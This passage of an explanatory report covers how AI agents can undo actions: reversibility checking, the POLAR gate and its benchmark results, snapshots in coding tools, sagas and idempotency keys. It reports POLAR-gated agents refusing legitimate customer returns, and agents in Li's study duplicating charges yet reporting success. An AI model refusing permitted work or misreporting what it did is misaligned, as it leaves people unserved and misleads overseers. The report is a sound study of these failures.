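Correct labels can also save work during a run. Zhai and colleagues tested this with simulated tools that they had labelled themselves. When a user changed the instructions partway through, their method found the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions and had no exact inverse, then rolled back to just before it. This discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for compensating everything and starting again. A language model rated the results similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The experiment did not test whether labels are likely to be correct, which Waghmare and Sufi's review puts in doubt.

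### Why searching for an undo is hard

A system can try to work out an undo for itself instead of trusting a label. Planning researchers have studied this problem for years. *On Reversing Actions* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber) points out that it differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown. The current state may not show which undo is correct, as with the cleared "do not call" marks described earlier.

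The search can also become very long. If an agent has 50 tools and undoing an action takes five steps, there are more than 312 million possible sequences of tools, before counting the arguments each call could take. Morak and colleagues proved that no shortcut works in every case unless one also exists for planning in general.

The proof turns any planning problem into a question about whether an action can be undone. Given the problem of getting from state *A* to goal *B*, it adds a blank state, an action that leads from the blank state to *A*, and another that leads from *B* back to the blank state. The first action is reversible exactly when some plan leads from *A* to *B*. A program that could always decide reversibility quickly could therefore also solve every planning problem quickly.

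Computer scientists call both problems PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve them with a manageable amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time, meaning that the work may multiply with each fact added to the problem. The difficulty depends on what kind of undo one wants:

- If one fixed, reasonably short sequence must work from every possible state, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed undo is easy to check, though finding one may still be slow. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, explain that the program needs to consider only the facts in the action's precondition, so it can check a single starting state.
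- If actions have uncertain outcomes, it matters whether the undo only has to be possible or has to be guaranteed. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, proved that checking for a possible undo is still PSPACE-complete. Checking for a guaranteed one is EXPTIME-complete, which means that some cases are certain to take exponential time.
- If actions have blanks to fill in, such as "move *package* to *place*", and the starting states can be any that a logical formula describes, no program can answer the question in every case. Morak and colleagues showed in 2026 that it becomes solvable again when the set of objects is fixed, although it may need an exponential amount of memory.

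These are worst cases, and everyday actions may be much easier to judge. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues used planners that can check a fact and choose the next step based on the result. For example, a plan to undo switching off a satellite instrument can check which way the satellite is pointing, because the instrument needs recalibrating after it is switched back on. Their checker settled many cases in standard planning problems and a cloud-computing application, but struggled with some large problems. They also tested for a looser kind of undo, which only has to lead to a state at least as good as the old one for reaching the goal.

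A system can also save time by searching for reverse plans beforehand. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), by Eiter, Erdem and Faber, proposes building a library of these plans, so that the system can look one up when it needs to undo something.

A planner can't reliably judge whether an action can be undone if its description of what the actions do is incomplete, however thoroughly it searches. Slides by the Australian research centre NICTA (2013) give the example of a virtual machine, a simulated computer rented from a cloud provider, which may have a different network address when it is restarted. If the description mentions only "running" and "stopped", a planner will conclude that starting the machine fully reverses stopping it, even though other programs may be unable to find the machine afterwards. Whether such a difference matters depends on what the operator needs.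 According to the slides, someone undoing a change in capacity can safely ignore a new creation date.

### POLAR, an inverse search for language-model agents

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, adapted inverse search for agents that handle customer service. POLAR avoids most of the search by having a person write down in advance how each tool could be undone. This person, the curator, gives every entry a weight *w* between 0 and 1 to express confidence in it. The entries use five relations:

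| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1, inverse | Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| T2, bounded reversibility | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3, compensation | Another tool offsets the action at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4, irreversible consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use voucher | 0 |
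| T5, external side effect | The action reaches an outside party, as an email does | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR goes through the following steps:

1. It rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made.
2. It looks up possible undo steps for each proposed call, starting with the most recent, and checks any conditions against the current state.
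3. It combines these steps into candidate undo sequences.
4. It scores each sequence by its weakest step.
5. It allows the change if at least one sequence scores 0.80 or more. Otherwise it replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

Suppose an agent proposes booking a hotel room that can be cancelled for a fee. The curator gives the cancellation a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, so POLAR allows the booking. If a higher fee raises the loss to 0.2, the score falls to 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76 and POLAR refuses the booking. An email to the hotel scores 0. If the agent proposes the first booking and the email together, the pair also scores 0, because POLAR uses the lowest score among the steps.

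Scoring a sequence by its weakest step means that an irreversible action lowers the score no matter how many harmless edits surround it. But it also means that ten bookings that each score 0.855 count as no riskier than one, although the operator might have to pay ten cancellation fees. POLAR adds up the losses only when choosing among sequences that have already passed.

The score also combines the curator's confidence that an undo will work with the loss the curator expects from it. A free undo that the curator is only 85.5% confident about gets 0.855, the same score as the hotel booking, where the curator is almost certain but expects a small loss. An operator might well want to treat these cases differently, perhaps by testing the uncertain undo and setting a budget for the fee.

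The choice of threshold matters a lot in some settings. Kang and colleagues examined logged decisions with at least one candidate. In the airline tasks, about 37% of these decisions had a candidate that passed at a threshold of 0.80, but only 18% had one that passed at 0.85. In the retail tasks, every decision had a passing candidate at both thresholds, and about half still had one at 0.90.

POLAR predicts whether an action can be undone without demonstrating it. The version Kang and colleagues tested did not run the undo or fully simulate the state the action would produce. If the curator forgets that a tool also sends an email, POLAR may approve the call because it still finds an inverse for the tool's other effect.

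### What POLAR did to agents' results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in three areas of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. They attempted 150 runs with POLAR and 150 without it for each of the 18 combinations of model and area. The table gives the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, first without POLAR and then with it.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
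|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

Rewards rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, including airline tasks with all four weaker models. The two strongest models did worse in both airline and retail, and their retail rewards fell by more than half. Some of the gains are also uncertain because many runs ended in technical errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that had finished both with and without POLAR, Gemini's airline gain shrank from 0.11 to 0.07, which could be due to chance.

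The retail losses may have occurred because POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which the curator had listed as external side effects. Customers regularly ask for both, so an agent that refuses to process them because it can't undo them later avoids an irreversible action but fails to do its job.

None of these results measures how much harm POLAR prevented. Task reward depends on whether the agent completed the customer's request correctly. A gate can lower the reward by refusing a legitimate return, or raise it by stopping a weak agent from making incorrect changes, reversible or not. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

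A further experiment suggests that much of the gain may come from refusing changes rather than from searching for ways to undo them. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses (T1). The airline list contains no T1 entries, so this version refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in a separate set of runs.

### Estimates learned from experience

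Labels and inverse search both depend on someone describing the tools correctly. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, some researchers have tried to do without such descriptions. Others have tried to use reversibility to limit the damage a program does while it learns.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) required an agent to explore only in ways that kept a sufficiently high chance of returning to where it started. One of their tests used simulated Mars terrain, where a rover could drive down a slope too steep to climb back up.

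*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017) trained a second policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) whose only task was to return the agent to its starting conditions. The system also learned to estimate how likely this reset policy was to succeed. If an action seemed likely to lead to a state the reset policy couldn't recover from, the system stopped the attempt and reset early. This estimate indicates whether the agent itself can recover, which is more useful to an operator than knowing that an undo exists in theory.

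Krakovna and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, went beyond the question of returning to one earlier state. They penalised an agent for making any state harder to reach than it would have been if the agent had done nothing:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the state after the action and *s*′ is the state that would have followed from doing nothing. *S* is the set of all states, and *R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. Its value is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, lower if getting there takes more steps, and 0 if the agent cannot get there.

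Suppose a computer holds one file, which may exist or not, and one setting, which may be on or off, so there are four possible states. Count a state as 1 if the agent can reach it at all. If the agent deletes the only copy of the file, it can no longer reach the two states in which the file exists, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The penalty for switching the setting off is 0, because the agent can still reach all four states.

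Comparing the action with doing nothing avoids penalizing the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. But the formula weights every state equally, so losing a shopping list could carry the same penalty as losing a customer database. It also sums over all possible states, which nobody can list for a company's email, files and customer accounts.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) found a way to learn about reversibility from the order of events. One of them, Ferret (2021), describes it in the blog post *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. When a glass falls off a table and breaks, the intact glass always comes first. A rubber ball bounces back up, so it is on the floor before it is at table height about as often as after. The researchers took pairs of moments from an agent's history, shuffled each pair and trained a neural network to put it back in order.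 If the network assigned a high enough probability to one state coming before the other, the system treated the change between them as irreversible.

One method used these estimates to subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each apparently irreversible action, and another used them to block such actions and make the agent choose again. In the Cartpole task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With a suitable threshold for blocking, even an agent choosing at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000.

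Sokoban is a more revealing test because many levels can't be solved without irreversible actions. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but that roughly half of all levels require at least one. The agent with the penalty solved nearly all of them, since it could still make an irreversible push when the reward was worth it. POLAR's veto doesn't let an agent make that choice, which may help explain its results in retail.

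Learning reversibility from the order of events can make an action look irreversible just because people don't usually undo it. If office staff close thousands of support tickets and never reopen one, the network will learn that open tickets always come before closed ones. It may then classify closing a ticket as irreversible, even though the same page has a "reopen" button. It can also miss real losses when two states look alike, for example when someone deletes a document and creates an empty one with the same name.

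### What has carried over to language-model agents

Work on software agents has also adopted graded judgments of reversibility in place of yes-or-no ones. Kang and colleagues cite the reinforcement-learning work as one source for POLAR's scores, although a curator sets those scores by hand. The choice between discouraging an irreversible action and forbidding it also reappears, in policies that require approval at one level and block the action at another.

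The training methods are harder to transfer. An agent can harmlessly push a box into a corner thousands of times in a game, but no company would let it repeatedly delete a live database to learn which deletions are permanent. Training with simulated tools would be safer, but someone would have to build the irreversible effects into the simulation, which again requires knowing about them.

A language model can judge a call without this kind of practice because it has already learned about emails, payments and files in training. Anthropic produced its 0.8% estimate by asking Claude to make such judgments. Kang and colleagues also compared POLAR with a version of an existing method, InferAct, in which a second model reads the conversation and allows or blocks each change. The InferAct version raised task reward in 9 of the 18 combinations, about as many as POLAR, but lowered it much less in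 retail. With gpt-oss-120B, the retail reward fell from 0.46 to 0.40 under InferAct and to 0.21 under POLAR. This may be because the conversation includes the customer's request for the return. Reading the conversation makes the judgment slower, though, and an attacker who can place text there may be able to influence it.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What it needs to know | How it is likely to fail |
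|---|---|---|
| Declared labels | What the tool does and how the operator has set it up | The label is right for the tool in general but wrong for this call, or the tool has changed since someone wrote it |
| Inverse search | Every relevant effect of each tool, and the current state | A missing effect makes a harmful action look reversible, or a missing inverse leads to needless refusals |
| Learned estimates | Enough relevant past experience, or a model with enough general knowledge | The estimate reflects habit or appearance, and is least reliable for rare and unfamiliar actions |

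The methods also differ in how easily an operator can find and correct the cause of a failure. An operator who finds a wrong label or a missing POLAR entry can fix it for every future call. When a neural network gives a wrong estimate, there is no single entry to fix, and retraining may introduce other errors.

Tools that run any command the agent writes are difficult for all of these methods. One call might list the files in a folder, and the next might erase a disk. A single label for the whole tool would have to be R4, which would put a gate on every harmless command. Argument rules and a curator's list of inverses can't cover every program an agent might write. A language model can read the command, but the command may run a script whose contents the model hasn't seen. For such tools, limiting what the command can reach, or saving a copy of everything it could change, is often more practical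 than predicting whether it can be undone.

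## Snapshots and version history

Most systems save only part of the state an agent could change, or save it only at certain moments, because copying all of it before each action would be slow and would soon fill the disk. Those choices determine what the operator can restore later.

### How systems save the earlier state

| Method | What it saves | When | Main cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
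| Undo log | The old value of each changed item | Just before each write | An extra write per change | Usually until the transaction commits |
| Copy-on-write snapshot | The original of each changed file | At the first write after the snapshot | Storage for whatever changes | Until someone deletes the snapshot |
| Git commit | The files that someone has added to Git | When a person or program asks for it | Little for text, more for large binary files | As long as the repository keeps it |
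| Database branch | The whole database at one moment | When someone creates the branch | Slower reads or slower branching | Until someone deletes the branch |
| Point-in-time recovery | A full backup and every later change | Continuously | Storage, and time to reapply the changes | As far back as the operator keeps both |
| Soft deletion | The deleted record | At deletion | Storage, and searches must skip the record | Until a scheduled purge |

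If an agent changes a customer's city from Leeds to York, an undo log like the one Gray described keeps "Leeds" so that the database can write it back. An agent's tool call often commits by itself, which ends the chance to roll back, so a developer who wants a longer undo window has to save the old values separately.

With *copy-on-write*, the agent's workspace starts as a set of references to the original files. The first time the agent writes to a file, the system makes a private copy and sends all later reads and writes there. Undoing the work means deleting the private copies. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which describes a workspace of this kind, contrasts it with giving each attempt its own Git working folder, which duplicates every file, including those the agent never changes. If an agent changes 50 MB of a 10 GB project, copy-on-write needs about 50 MB of extra storage and full duplication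 needs 10 GB. The saving is smaller for large files on file systems that can't share parts of a file, because the system copies the whole file at the first write. Changing one row in a 4 GB database file would then use 4 GB of extra storage.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which creating a copy-on-write workspace took under 350 microseconds, regardless of the size of the original file system. At that speed, a system could take a new snapshot before every tool call with little delay.

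A snapshot of a whole machine also helps with tools that can run any command the agent writes, which nobody can label, as the previous section explained. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the machine's entire file system after every turn. The copy includes software the agent installed and files it wrote outside the project folder, whichever command produced them. It does not include the machine's memory, so programs that were running have to start again. The system saves the agent's context from the same moment with each copy. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores files and context together, but lets the agent decide when to go back. The agent first writes a note on what it has learned, such as which explanations of a bug turned out to be wrong, and the system adds the note to the restored context so that the agent is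 less likely to repeat the mistake.

Point-in-time recovery restores a database to its state at a chosen moment. If the agent in the customer-records example began merging at 3:00 p.m., an operator could load the previous night's backup and reapply the logged changes up to 2:59. This recovers every record but loses every order that arrived after 3:00. To keep those orders, the operator can recover into a separate copy of the database and use it to replace only the damaged records in the live one.

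Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it from ordinary searches. In the example, it would have kept the forty newer records. It would not have been enough to undo the merge, because the agent also overwrote the street address in each older record and soft deletion does not save overwritten values.

### Branching a database

A database branch looks to an agent like its own copy of the database but shares unchanged data with the original. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) distinguishes systems that build branches from the database's log of changes, such as Neon, from systems such as Dolt, which store each piece of data under an identifier computed from its contents. In both types of system, a new branch is little more than a pointer.

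According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents on Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often.

Current databases handle that much branching poorly. In *BranchBench*, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) found that systems designed for fast branching became between 5 and 4,000 times slower to read as branches were created from other branches. Systems with fast reads took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create branches and switch between them. In a 1,000-step search described in *Agentic Data Environments*, Neon completed 3% of the steps before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches, and Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version completed 17% in two hours. But these searches try hundreds or thousands of alternatives. A company that makes one branch before each clean-up puts far less load on its database, so the results are mainly a reason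 not to branch at every step.

Nous Research's Hermes Agent can snapshot a project before destructive operations, but version 2 turned this off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that most users never roll back and that the copies take up considerable space over time. The few users who need to roll back will have a snapshot only if they turned the feature on beforehand.

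An agent that can delete backups may destroy them along with the data. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes that a separate process, which the agent cannot modify, should save the state before any destructive action. The design blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in its default configuration, but that figure measures how well it rejects bad actions, not how well it restores the saved state.

### What coding agents save

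Several coding agents take snapshots automatically. The companies' documentation describes quite different coverage.

| Feature | What it saves | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Files changed by its editing tools, with a restore point at each prompt | Files changed only by shell commands; most subagents' edits; most edits from outside the session; linked files; changes to directories; remote and network files |
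| Cursor, checkpoints | The agent's changes, with a restore point at each prompt that leads to code changes | Manual edits; the work of cloud and background agents |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Changes made by its editing tools | Manual edits; changes made through the shell tool |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | All project files, before each approved edit | Anything outside the project |
| Codex CLI | No file snapshots since April 2026 | All file changes |

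All of these features save files, so none of them can reverse a change to a remote database or recall a message.

The exclusion of shell commands is probably the most serious gap in Claude Code. Anthropic warns that if the agent deletes a folder of test data with a shell command, the rewind menu cannot restore it. Anthropic's guide for developers who build agents on the same software notes a partial exception, which is that a rewind can restore a file if an editing tool has also changed it in the main conversation. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, an earlier version of that guide, lists the exclusions for directories and for remote and network files. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent restore points in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

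Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's computer, separately from Git. They survive a restart but disappear if the user deletes the chat, according to a reply in the forum thread *Checkpoint storage question*. Cloud and background agents have no restore button by design, according to another reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user reported that restoring a checkpoint undid the main agent's changes but not those of its helper agents.

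Restoring a checkpoint changes the files and can itself go wrong. A reply in the thread *Critical Data Loss Bug* acknowledges a fault in which Cursor's undo deleted files instead of reverting them. The reply advises users, until a fix arrives, to commit their work to Git often before rolling back an agent's changes.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has one kind of undo that can reverse too little and another that can reverse too much. The first, described in Google's *Rewind*, reverses only changes made by the agent's editing tools, so it can leave damage from a shell command in place. The second, described in Google's *Checkpointing*, is off by default. It saves the whole project in a hidden Git repository and can return every project file to its saved state. This should undo a shell command's damage within the project, but it will also remove anything the user has written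 there since the save.

OpenAI's Codex used to have a similar feature. The note that introduced it, *feat: git tooling for undo*, describes "ghost commits", which recorded the project's files in Git without appearing in its history. Restoring one did not affect files that Git was not tracking. According to *Commit Graph* (2026), a log of changes to the Codex code, OpenAI removed these snapshots on 27 April 2026, and the undo command now reports only that it is unavailable. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a command that shows what has changed and another that copies the conversation into a new thread, but none that restores files. However, a user's post, *Granular change review using Git in Codex*, describes an "Undo" button in Codex that typically reverts an entire task, even when the user wants to discard only part of it.

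### When someone else has edited the file

Suppose an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then corrects a phone number in the third. An hour later someone notices that the agent's paragraph is wrong. There are three common ways to restore the document:

- *Unconditional restoration* loads the saved copy over the current file. This removes the bad paragraph and the colleague's correction with it.
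- *Restoration only if unchanged* first checks whether the file still matches what the agent last wrote. Here it doesn't, so the system leaves the file alone and a person has to sort it out.
- *Three-way merging* compares the version before the agent's edit, the version just after it, and the current one. The first comparison shows what the agent changed and the second shows what other people changed. The system removes the agent's changes and keeps the others, and stops if both affect the same lines.

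Waghmare and Sufi tested all three on four versions of a small text file, which differed in character set and line endings. They tested each version in four situations, for a total of 48 observations. The four observations in each cell of the table below all had the same result.

| After the agent's edit | Unconditional | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored it | Restored it | Restored it |
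| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| No saved copy existed | Blocked the agent's edit beforehand | Blocked the agent's edit beforehand | Blocked the agent's edit beforehand |

Unconditional restoration always brought back the original text, but it erased later work in all eight cases that had any. Merging did best, but it compares text, not meaning. If the colleague had added "see the new deadline above" to the third paragraph, a merge would remove the deadline and keep the sentence that refers to it.

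GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, describes both of the simpler policies. *Rolling back changes made during a GitHub Copilot CLI session* warns that rewinding returns the entire workspace to the snapshot, which reverts the user's own edits, deletes any files created since, and cannot be undone. A newer guide says that Copilot skips any file whose contents no longer match what it last wrote, but the old warning is still on the same page. A user would have to try a rewind on something unimportant to find out which policy applies. The newer version also saves no file changes from a turn that altered more than 500 files, although users would particularly want to undo a mistake on that scale.

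### Tests on Git, SQLite and browser drafts

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six Git and SQLite tools through 16 situations with two sample texts each, which gave 32 observations. A complete repeat produced the same results. Undoing an ordinary Git commit restored everything they measured, but other undos went wrong:

- The undo that failed during a merge of two branches, as mentioned earlier, brought back the files but not the markers that tell Git about the merge. If the user then committed again, Git would record an ordinary version with no link to the second branch.
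- When a colleague had committed after the agent, an undo aimed at the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.
- When someone had added a row to a table that the agent had created, dropping the table deleted the row too. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that compared only the two states would have counted this as a success.

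In the second and third situations, a check for later commits or rows stopped the undo and preserved the later work. The same idea works for individual values. For an update to a SQLite row, the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written. This preserved later changes to both that row and other rows.

Their browser experiment covered 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, each run twice. They varied how the web page saved a draft and how the user reopened the page. When the page saved the text on the computer at every change, all three browsers recovered the exact draft, even if the user only opened the address again. When the page saved only the first edit, opening the address again recovered only that edit. Restarting Chromium or Firefox lost any plain-text draft that the page had not saved on the computer, and opening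 the page in a separate browser profile lost even the saved ones. Recovery therefore depended largely on when and where the page had last saved. The researchers operated Safari through its normal interface and automated the other two, so the differences between browsers may come partly from the method.

Waghmare and Sufi ran all of these tests on small, made-up files, databases and forms chosen to check particular claims. The tests show that a specific undo can fail, but not how often undos fail in practice. Later edits were always complete before the undo began, so the results don't cover edits made during the restoration.

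Backups may remove fewer approval requests than the case for undo implies. Waghmare and Sufi took recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and counted how often a gate based on their classes would have asked for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, and letting the agent proceed whenever it had a confirmed private backup would have removed one of those requests. In 949 runs with planted malicious instructions, the same rule would have removed 14 of 765 requests. Only additions to files qualified, and the agents mostly handled messages, bookings and customer accounts, so a coding agent would presumably gain more.

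### Rewind, repair and replay

Merging text is no help when the damaged system is a mail server with thousands of users. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email store that protects later work in another way. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter badly on Monday, the filter discards legitimate mail, and nobody notices until Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would lose two days of mail. In their system, the operator instead takes three steps:

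1. *Rewind.* The operator returns everything on disk, including the operating system, to its state before the mistake.
2. *Repair.* The operator fixes the filter, or makes any other change that seems necessary.
3. *Replay.* The system carries out the past two days' deliveries and user requests again, this time with the corrected filter.

A program between the users and the mail server records every request so that it can be replayed. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did, because reapplying the server's stored results would bring back the original errors and overwrite the repair. The rewind, however, restores stored data directly, because the operator may not know which parts the fault has corrupted. Replay uses the same code as everyday requests, so bugs in that code are likely to show up before an emergency.

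Replay can change messages that users have already read. If the corrected filter removes one of them, the reader may wonder where it went. Brown and Patterson accept any change to mail that nobody has seen, since that is often the purpose of the repair. For mail that someone has seen, they rely on the log, which also records when the system shows something to a user. During replay, the system checks whether a seen message is about to change or disappear, and if so runs a compensating step designed for email. The mailbox is therefore not restored exactly, but most of the later work survives.

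Brown and Patterson report a small slowdown and say that a single disk of the time could hold days or weeks of the log.

The same approach could help with the customer records. An operator could rewind the database, remove the agent's merges from the log and replay the day's orders. But every change would have to pass through the recording program, so the approach suits services with a small, well-defined set of requests better than an agent with a general-purpose shell. Replay can also misapply requests that depended on the mistake. If a clerk updated a phone number in a merged record, the operator cannot tell from the log which of the two women the clerk meant.

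### What a restoration claim must contain

Waghmare and Sufi argue that the existence of an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A claim that someone can restore the earlier state should be specific enough to test. For the customer-records merge, it might read as follows:

- *State covered:* every field in both records of each pair, and the links from those records to orders and invoices.
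- *Authority:* the account that runs the restoration can already write to all of these tables. The agent's account cannot delete the saved copies.
- *Procedure:* a script saves the current records, in case the restoration itself goes wrong, and then writes the old values back. Someone has run it on a test copy of the database and compared every field.
- *Retention period:* the company keeps the copies for 60 days, because some customers will not notice a wrong address until their next monthly bill.
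- *Protection of later work:* the script restores a record only if it still matches what the agent wrote, and lists the others for a person to resolve. The test included records that someone had edited after the merge.

The company would need to repeat the test whenever the tools or the structure of the database changed.

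## Compensating for actions that cannot be erased

An agent that has booked the wrong hotel has to ask the hotel to cancel, because the booking is in the hotel's records, which the agent can't overwrite by restoring a saved copy. If the task involves several companies, someone also has to decide which steps to reverse, in what order, and what to do if one refuses.

### How a saga works

Database researchers devised a scheme for this in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long transactions from holding on to a database's resources and delaying everyone else's shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits by itself. Each step has a compensating step, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If the first *k* steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensations backwards:

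*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The database guarantees that either the whole saga finishes or compensating steps run to make up for the steps that were completed. The tradeoff is that, unlike in a transaction like Gray's, other users can see each step as soon as it finishes and can act on it before a later failure causes it to be reversed.

A compensating step has to allow for changes others have made since the original step. If a step adds $100 to an account, its compensation should subtract $100. Restoring the old balance would erase any other deposit made in the meantime.

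### A trip that falls through

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car. Suppose the flight costs $400 and is refundable, and the hotel costs $300 and charges $50 to cancel.

| Step | What happens | Traveller's net payment |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | The agent books the flight | $400 |
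| *T*₂ | The agent books the hotel | $700 |
| *T*₃ | The car company has no cars left | $700 |
| *C*₂ | The agent cancels the hotel, which keeps $50 | $450 |
| *C*₁ | The agent cancels the flight for a full refund | $50 |

There is no *C*₃ because the car company never took a booking. The traveller loses $50, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while holding the room.

The agent works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to guests with a flight booking, for example, cancelling the flight first might raise the price of the room. When the bookings don't depend on each other, deadlines may matter more. If the flight is refundable for only ten more minutes, the agent should cancel it first.

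The order of the original steps also affects the cost. If one car booking in ten fails, booking the car last costs an average of $5 a trip in hotel cancellation fees. Booking it first costs nothing, provided the agent can cancel the car for free if the hotel is full. For the same reason, the agent should buy any non-refundable ticket last.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, first retries a failed call if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses every completed step, including a flight that the traveller might have preferred to keep, since there may be a train from the airport.

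The cancellation can fail too. If the hotel's website is down, the agent can try again later, cancel the flight in the meantime, and ask a person to phone the hotel before the fee goes up. RAC's published procedure instead stops at the first failed compensation and sends the user an error report, so here the flight would stay booked until someone read the report. If the hotel never agrees to cancel, the traveller loses $300 instead of $50. A saga's guarantee therefore depends on its compensations succeeding, and an agent can't force another company to carry one out.

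### When nobody knows whether a call worked

The failed car booking was easy to handle because the company said no. Suppose instead that the agent sends the hotel booking and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the hotel may have made the booking but its reply was lost, or the hotel may still be working on it. If the agent tries again, it may book two rooms. If it gives up and reverses the saga, it may leave a room booked because it doesn't know there is anything to cancel.

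An agent can check for a booking before trying again, but the check can miss a request that is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested such checks in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs if their instructions told them to do everything exactly once, while weaker models did so in 18%. When the original request was still on its way, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

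Li proves that better checking cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once. Suppose an agent always rebooks a hotel room if no booking has appeared after ten minutes. This works if the hotel never received the request. But if the request takes eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten, rebooks, and ends up with two rooms. The same argument applies to any time limit. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish it.

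In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A customer who has paid twice may not get a refund if neither the agent nor its operator knows about the second charge. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a refunded customer was still charged twice.

### One key for every attempt

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent's software attaches to a request. The service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If the agent gets no answer to a booking request, it can resend the request with the same key. If the hotel has already made the booking, it will return the same confirmation, and if the original request arrives late, the hotel will ignore it. The agent can keep retrying until it gets an answer, and can retry a cancellation in the same way.

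When Li changed the simulated services so that they all accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it tried again.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests computing the key that identifies a request from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to some period. If the period is an hour and the software recomputes the key for each attempt, an order sent at 2:59 and retried at 3:01 will have two different keys, and the shop may fill it twice. Two deliberate orders for the same item in the same clock hour will share a key, so the shop will ignore the second. It is safer to create the key once, when the agent decides to act, and reuse it for any retries.

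Services also keep keys for only a limited time. In the scenario that *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses to test agents, the service keeps them for 24 hours. After that, the old key no longer makes a retry safe, and the agent needs proof that the first attempt failed and can't still take effect.

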